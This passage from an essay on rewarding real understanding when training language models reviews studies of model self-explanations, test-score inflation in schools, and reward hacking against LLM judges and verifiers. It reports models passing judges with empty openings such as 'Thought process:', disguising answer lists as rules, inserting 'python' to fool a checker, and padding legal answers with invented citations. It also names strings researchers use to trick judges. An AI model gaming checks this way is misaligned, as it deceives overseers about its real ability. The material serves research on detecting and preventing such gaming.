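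Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. When trained to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, both models improved greatly on new cases and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation.

Training the models to write explanations was less successful. Five readers, ranging from a small Gemma model to Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without the explanations. Explanations written before training didn't help. Those written after training helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with no explanation. Karvonen and colleagues describe the trained explanations as confident, specific and often wrong. In a separate test with planted opinions, the smaller model attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases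 where the opinion had affected the answer and 82% of those where it hadn't.

The same explanations can improve a weak reader's predictions and worsen a strong reader's. Suppose the explanations point to the right prediction 65% of the time, and both readers always follow them. A weak reader who would have been right 55% of the time gains 10 percentage points, and a strong reader who would have been right 80% of the time loses 15. A reward based on the weak reader's predictions would reinforce explanations that make the strong reader less accurate.

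### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the task. Hase and Potts's cue experiments have one planted influence, and the reader only needs to know whether it mattered. The conversations that Karvonen and colleagues studied are often long and have several plausible causes. Hase and Potts's gains shrank to about two points on related questions, which are still simpler than those conversations.

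The training methods also differ. Hase and Potts checked each piece of reasoning against the model's actual answer to the altered question, and trained the model away from reasoning that misled the reader. Karvonen and colleagues trained their models to imitate the investigator's reports, which they acknowledge are often partly wrong. No reader took part in that training, so nothing penalised a model for confidently reporting the wrong cause. Their result is therefore a warning about imitating good explanations, but only indirect evidence about a reward based on a reader's predictions.

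The readers had different needs too. A reader who sees only an answer knows little about whether a cue changed it, so almost any honest admission helps. Karvonen and colleagues' strongest readers could already predict well from the conversation, so explanations could help them less and mislead them more. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference matters. A more direct comparison would train models on the natural cases with a reward from strong readers.

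### People and models as readers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from seeing the question again, but the rise in confidence with little gain in accuracy resembles the result for Carpenter's students after the fluent lecture.

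Explanations sometimes led participants to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive without being diagnostic.

Language models acting as readers gained far more from the explanations. A weaker one gained about 31 points on average and a stronger one about 15. Part of the gain may come from more guessing, because the weaker reader scored as low as 40.5% without explanations on one kind of yes-or-no question, where guessing would have scored about 50%. On the questions that people also answered, the model reader's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. A developer who trains with model readers therefore can't assume that people will benefit equally.

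Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested the effect of fluency more directly. Three models answered questions about a passage, and a program identified which part of the passage had most influenced each answer. A model reader then tried to predict the models' answers to other questions about the passage. Its accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points when a fixed template quoted the most influential sentence, but by only about two points when a language model turned the program's findings into more fluent prose.

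The models' own step-by-step reasoning improved predictions the most, by 18 to 24 points, but most of the gain carried over to predicting other models. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2. So about three-quarters of the gain probably came from information about the passage that helped predict any of the models' answers.

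### Knowing oneself and knowing a subject

The remaining quarter could reflect some insight by the model into itself, but other studies disagree about how much insight models have. Mayne and colleagues compared each model's explanations with those from different models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage, as a model trained on data about another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model could.

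In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how removing a hint would change its answer. They based the correct explanations on the model's behaviour before training and penalised other changes in its behaviour. Its behaviour still shifted slightly. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though it was trained to describe the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

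A model could have perfect insight of this kind and still not understand a subject. Benny could explain his wrong rule for decimals well enough for anyone to predict his answers, so he would earn almost the full reward, while the inarticulate mechanic would earn very little.

Rewarding predictability removes one advantage of fluency, because a reader's approval adds nothing to the reward unless the prediction is correct. But a fluent explanation can still increase the reward by convincing a reader who knows too little to question it, as with the weak reader who gained 10 points. Explanations can also get longer. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without the rewriting step, the average chain of thought grew from 137 words to 187, while with rewriting it stayed at about 133. To limit these effects, a developer can use strong readers for the reward and, as with student models,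 test a sample of the explanations on people.

The developer can also reward understanding of the subject by requiring the model to answer the altered questions correctly. In the disease table, only the model that counts the positive results would then earn the reward. The faithful explanation of the wrong answer would earn nothing, but it would still usefully show the developer that the model is ignoring how common the disease is.

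## Whether the tests still work once a model is trained on them

Schools have long had this problem, because teachers and pupils adapt to any test that carries rewards. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people base decisions on a number, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. This is Campbell's law, which is closely related to Goodhart's law. He thought achievement tests could be useful under normal teaching but would lose their value once the scores became the goal of teaching.

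### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, looked for this effect in a large, poor, urban school district in the United States. The district used a commercial test they call Test C until 1986, and another, Test B, from 1987. The scores are for third-graders tested in spring and are in grade equivalents, with a national median of 3.7. In mathematics, the typical school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C and 3.7 in the first year of Test B. By 1990 its score on Test B had risen to 4.3.

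Koretz and colleagues then gave Test C again in 1990, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. On up-to-date norms, the typical school scored 3.7, the same as on an unfamiliar test in 1987. Scores rose in between only on the test that teachers were preparing pupils for. The two unfamiliar tests have different scales, so the exact match is partly luck. But pupils who took both Test C and the familiar test in 1990 also did much worse on Test C, with a median at the 51st percentile instead of the 67th. In reading, the difference was only four percentile points.

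Lack of effort can't explain much of the pupils' lower scores on the test that didn't count. Koretz and colleagues checked this by giving another sample a second version of Test B. That version didn't count either, yet the median mathematics score was at the 78th percentile on both versions.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the study leaves its district and tests unnamed, which does make it hard to check. Later comparisons used named tests. In New York State, eighth-grade mathematics scores rose by 0.57 standard deviations in three years on a new state test, but by only 0.08 on a national test that teachers had no reason to prepare for.

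An example from Massachusetts shows how scores can rise without learning. Questions about Pythagoras' theorem usually used triangles with sides of 3, 4 and 5 or 5, 12 and 13, because most students can't work out awkward square roots. A test-preparation book told students to memorise those two sets of numbers. A student who memorised them could answer the questions without knowing the theorem, but couldn't find the longest side if the two shorter sides were 4 and 7. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that real gains require students to do well with "unfamiliar particulars", a phrase he borrowed from Audrey Qualls.

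### The argument for the four tests

The case for rewarding transfer, prediction, error detection and teaching instead of fluent explanation has three premises:

1. The wording of an answer earns nothing.
2. A model can't pass without understanding the subject.
3. Training a model to pass doesn't change this.

If all three were true, training could raise the reward only by improving the model's understanding. All three can fail.

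### When a judge reads the answer

When a program checks a numerical answer against the correct one, the wording of the response doesn't affect the reward. But many answers aren't numbers, and developers usually have a language model judge those.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run that collapsed when the model stopped solving problems and began to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge kept marking these as correct, although it was given the question and the right answer and only had to decide whether the response matched.

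Zhao and colleagues then gave other judges the words "Thought process:" as the whole answer to questions from many subjects. Llama 3 70B accepted it 73.0% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9%, o1 3.4% and Claude 4 0.5%. Llama 3 70B also accepted a single blank space 76.8% of the time. To fix this, they cut 20,000 responses down to their first sentence, labelled them wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The new judge accepted almost no openings without an answer, including ones it hadn't trained on.

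Those judges are old, and this loophole is easy to close once someone knows about it, but there are others to look for. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) lists strings that researchers now try on judges, such as "The answer is correct" wrapped in web-page formatting, or the same claim in French.

How often a judge errs matters less than whether the model can learn to cause the errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach this conclusion from a review of 58 studies. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, at random. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

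$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If the checker gets 40% of its verdicts backwards, $J$ is 0.2, so the reward is a fifth as informative as it should be, but it still favours right answers. In a roughly similar experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write "python" and finished with an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trick worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt it.

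That last result implies that tests of understanding, which are supposed to be hard, give a model more to gain from a trick than easy tests do. If a trick works half the time, a model that earns the reward honestly 60% of the time gains nothing by using it. On a test that the model passes honestly only 5% of the time, the same trick earns the reward ten times as often as honest work.

Judges can also reward style in less obvious ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a model against a reward model that graded each step of its reasoning. When the researchers had the responses rephrased, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. To address this, a developer could have another model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before the judge sees it. The rewriting model might also correct mistakes, so the developer would need to test it on answers with known errors.

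Using a panel of judges helps less than one might hope. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier judges make such similar mistakes that together they are worth about two independent votes. Some biases also take a while to show. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted eight biases in judges. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, so a short trial run could have missed most of the problem.

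### Passing without the skill

Even without a judge, a model may be able to pass a test without understanding anything. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of toy trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that separated them. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. A checker applied the model's rule to the same trains and marked it correct if it gave the right direction for every train.

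Some models wrote a list (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on), which passes but contains no rule. GPT-5 sometimes made such a list look like a rule, by writing that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1. The older GPT-4 models never did this, and neither did Ministral, which hadn't been trained with verifiable rewards. Together, the models gave 40 such answers on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort and 84 at its highest.

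The developer can fix this by renaming the trains and cars before checking an answer, so that a list of names fails but a rule about red cars still works. Helff and colleagues trained one copy of a model with the ordinary checker and another with the renaming checker. The first copy increasingly earned reward for answers that failed after renaming, and the second didn't. But renaming catches only lists of names. A very long rule that described every eastbound train by the colours and lengths of all its cars would still pass, and the developer would need new trains to expose it.

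Models can also guess the answers to multiple-choice tests. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) argues for wrong options that faulty reasoning would lead to, so that a model with a wrong idea picks a wrong answer. In the disease problem where 10% of people are ill, the right answer is 53%. Good wrong options would be 9%, the false-alarm rate, and 90%, the detection rate, because a model that misunderstands the problem might copy either one. If the wrong options were 0%, 100% and 250%, a model with almost any wrong idea would still reach the right answer by elimination.

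A checker can also measure something that both experts and non-experts can produce. In an extreme example from *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for markers of fluency (citing cases, using legal terms and writing at length), whether or not its answer was right.

| On 320 new questions | Before training | After training |
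|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Case citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Responses that gave an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |

The model mostly stopped answering. The set-up may partly or wholly explain this, because the answer had to come last, responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the reward kept rising for text longer than that. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of tokens. They also trained only one model, once. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model lost any legal ability, but the reward clearly rose while the answers became useless.

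Their audit of the citations is more relevant to tests of understanding because it uses a check that a developer might adopt. The check passes a case name if both parties' names have at least three letters. All 12 case names in a sample of the trained model's responses passed, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Finding out which cases exist would require looking them up in a database.

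### When scores rise for another reason

If a developer trains a model on a sound test and its scores rise on new questions, that doesn't necessarily mean the reward taught the model something. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

Random rewards ought to teach nothing. If the advantage $A$ has no connection with the answer $y$, the average update is

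$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

because advantages average zero within a group. The gain has to come from somewhere else, and researchers disagree about where. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. In their account it strengthens habits the model already has, in this case a habit of reasoning in computer code.

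*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains from random rewards to memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training Llama with random rewards had little effect or made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that the training triggers recall of memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is the full explanation, and Gupta and Joshi note that the paper found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

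In a later experiment, reported in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers told a version of the model OLMo-2 to solve a mathematics problem, but gave it random tokens instead of the problem and rewarded its answers by coin toss. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Memorised questions can't easily explain this gain. The researchers suggest that the model already had the ability and that the training made it easier to use.

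Whichever explanation is right, a developer who rewards transfer or prediction should also train a copy of the model with random rewards. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model gained 29.1 points when right answers were rewarded, only 7.7 more than it gained with random rewards. Without that comparison, the whole gain would have looked like the effect of rewarding right answers.

### The cheapest way to pass each test

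A developer can look for weaknesses by asking how a model could earn each reward with the least effort.

| Test | What earns the reward | Where a judge may enter | Cheapest way to pass without understanding | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Right answers to hidden variants | Grading open-ended answers | Learn how the variants usually differ from the original | Keep whole types of change out of training |
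| Prediction | Probabilities that match outcomes | Deciding whether a vague forecast came true | Keep a tally of similar cases | Ask for exact forecasts, and change a condition that used to be constant |
| Error detection | Naming the flawed step, or passing sound work | Grading explanations of the error | Recognise signs of planting, such as a total that no longer adds up | Work a wrong idea through consistently, and include sound work from the same source |
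| Teaching | A student model's improvement | Grading the tutor's manner or the student's open-ended answers | Give away the answer, or recite someone else's explanation | Score new problems, and let the student ask questions |

The tests have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use several together. For example, knowing how variants of a problem usually differ won't help a model teach, and reciting an explanation won't help it find a mistake in unfamiliar work.

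### Combining the tests

Imagine a system that understands nothing but passes a weak transfer test 90% of the time, a prediction test 50%, an error-detection test 40% and a teaching test 50%. If the passes are independent, it passes all four with probability

$$0.9\times0.5\times0.4\times0.5=0.09$$

If the system's passes on the four tests overlap as much as possible, it passes all four whenever it passes the hardest one, which is 40% of the time. That could happen if the same judge graded every test and accepted the same empty opening each time, or if all four tests covered a topic whose answers the system had memorised. The tests therefore need to differ in how they are graded as well as in what they cover. For example, one could compare forecasts with hospital records and another could measure a student model's results.

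Requiring a system to pass all four tests also fails some systems that do understand the subject. If such a system has an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it passes all four only 66% of the time. A more lenient rule is to accept any system that passes at least three. The last column of this table assumes that 100 of every 1,000 systems understand the subject.

| Rule | Passes without understanding | Passes with understanding | Share of those who pass that understand |
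|---|---|---|---|
| All four, independent passes | 9% | 66% | 45% |
| All four, but passes without understanding coincide | 40% | 66% | 15% |
| At least three, independent passes | 41.5% | 95% | 20% |

The last column shows the same base-rate problem as the disease example. Even under the strictest rule, 81 of the 900 systems without understanding pass, as do 66 of the 100 that have it, so more than half of the systems that pass lack understanding.

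Longer tests reduce the effect of bad luck. If each test had 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, a system with a 90% chance of getting each question right would pass all four tests about 99% of the time. But longer tests don't help against shortcuts, because a system that has learned how the variants differ can use that on every question. They also don't help the mechanic who understands engines but can't explain them. She would fail the teaching test however long it was, so requiring all four would exclude her, though she could still pass under the lenient rule.

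For training, the reward also has to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. If a model is rewarded only for passing all four tests, and does so on 9% of its attempts, 47% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model learns nothing from those groups because every attempt gets the same reward. Adding up the four test scores instead would usually give the attempts different rewards, so the model could learn from partial successes.

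All-or-nothing scoring gives a model the most reward for improving on its weakest test. Suppose a model passes the transfer test 90% of the time, error detection 40%, and the other two tests 50% each. If passes are independent, raising the error-detection rate to 41% adds 0.225 percentage points to the chance of passing all four, since $0.9\times0.5\times0.5=0.225$. Raising the transfer rate to 91% adds only 0.1. Under summed scoring, both improvements add the same amount, so a model can gain just as much by improving on whichever test is easiest to game.

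Summing also requires the developer to get the weights right. Under Sahoo and Shenk's reward, the response "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the long responses late in training scored about 1.0. A bonus for correct answers would have to exceed about 2.1 points for a short correct answer to outscore a long non-answer.

A developer could train a model on the sum of its scores on the four tests, so that it learns from partial success. The developer could then require a pass on all four, or a good reason for an exception, before concluding that the model understands.

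### Tests kept out of training

Whatever the scoring rule, the developer needs some tests that the model never trains on. The national test played this role for New York's schools. If scores rise only on the tests used in training, the model has probably learned something about those tests instead of the subject. The separate tests also have to measure something different from the reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect empty legal style, but it depended mostly on length, which the reward was already increasing. By the end of training, the score was close to its maximum for nearly every response, so it was of little use.

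Withheld tests also become less reliable when developers use them to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all of which would get 70% on a test with unlimited questions, and tries each on the same 400 withheld questions. The best will score about 74% by luck alone. If the developer releases that version and reports 74%, the score is inflated because the developer used it to pick the version, even though no model trained on the questions. The developer needs a new set of questions for the final measurement.

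New questions are expensive when experts must write and check them. Egashira and colleagues' experiments with combining a less expensive, flawed checker and occasional use of a correct one had discouraging results. Using the correct checker on every tenth training step was enough when the flaw was mild. With the worst flaws, preventing collapse took a correct checker on every second step, and the model still exploited the flaw.

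Finding flaws before training is often cheaper. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing a checker on many bad answers to see which it accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated process repaired nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. They also describe a reward model that resisted deliberate attacks but failed once a model was trained against it, so checking beforehand doesn't replace tests withheld from training.

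### Subjects without an answer key

Questions in ethics or literary interpretation often have no agreed answer, so developers who train models on such open-ended tasks commonly give the judge a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest contains. It proposes leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single template reliably earns the reward.

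A better judge solves only part of the problem. With a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' model got credit for more and more criteria it hadn't met. A strong judge stopped that, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this preference to the rubric, which left out qualities such as relevance and factual precision.

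The four tests can replace the judge for some of the work. Suppose a model reads only the first half of an unpublished story and argues that the narrator is lying. It can predict which of the narrator's claims the second half will contradict, and a reader can check. A developer can also show the model an interpretation that relies on a speech attributed to the wrong character and see whether it notices the error. But two careful readers may agree on every fact of this kind and still disagree about what the story means.

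In ethics, a developer can check whether a model applies its own stated principle to a new case. GPT-5.2 failed to do this when the men and women in a driving dilemma changed places. The developer can also plant an invalid step in a moral argument, or have the model predict how people who hold a particular moral theory will judge a case and then ask those people. A model with terrible values could pass all of these tests, because they measure whether it understands moral arguments, not whether its own conclusions are right. Rewarding the conclusions would still require someone to judge them, and a persuasive style could influence that judgement as much as any other.
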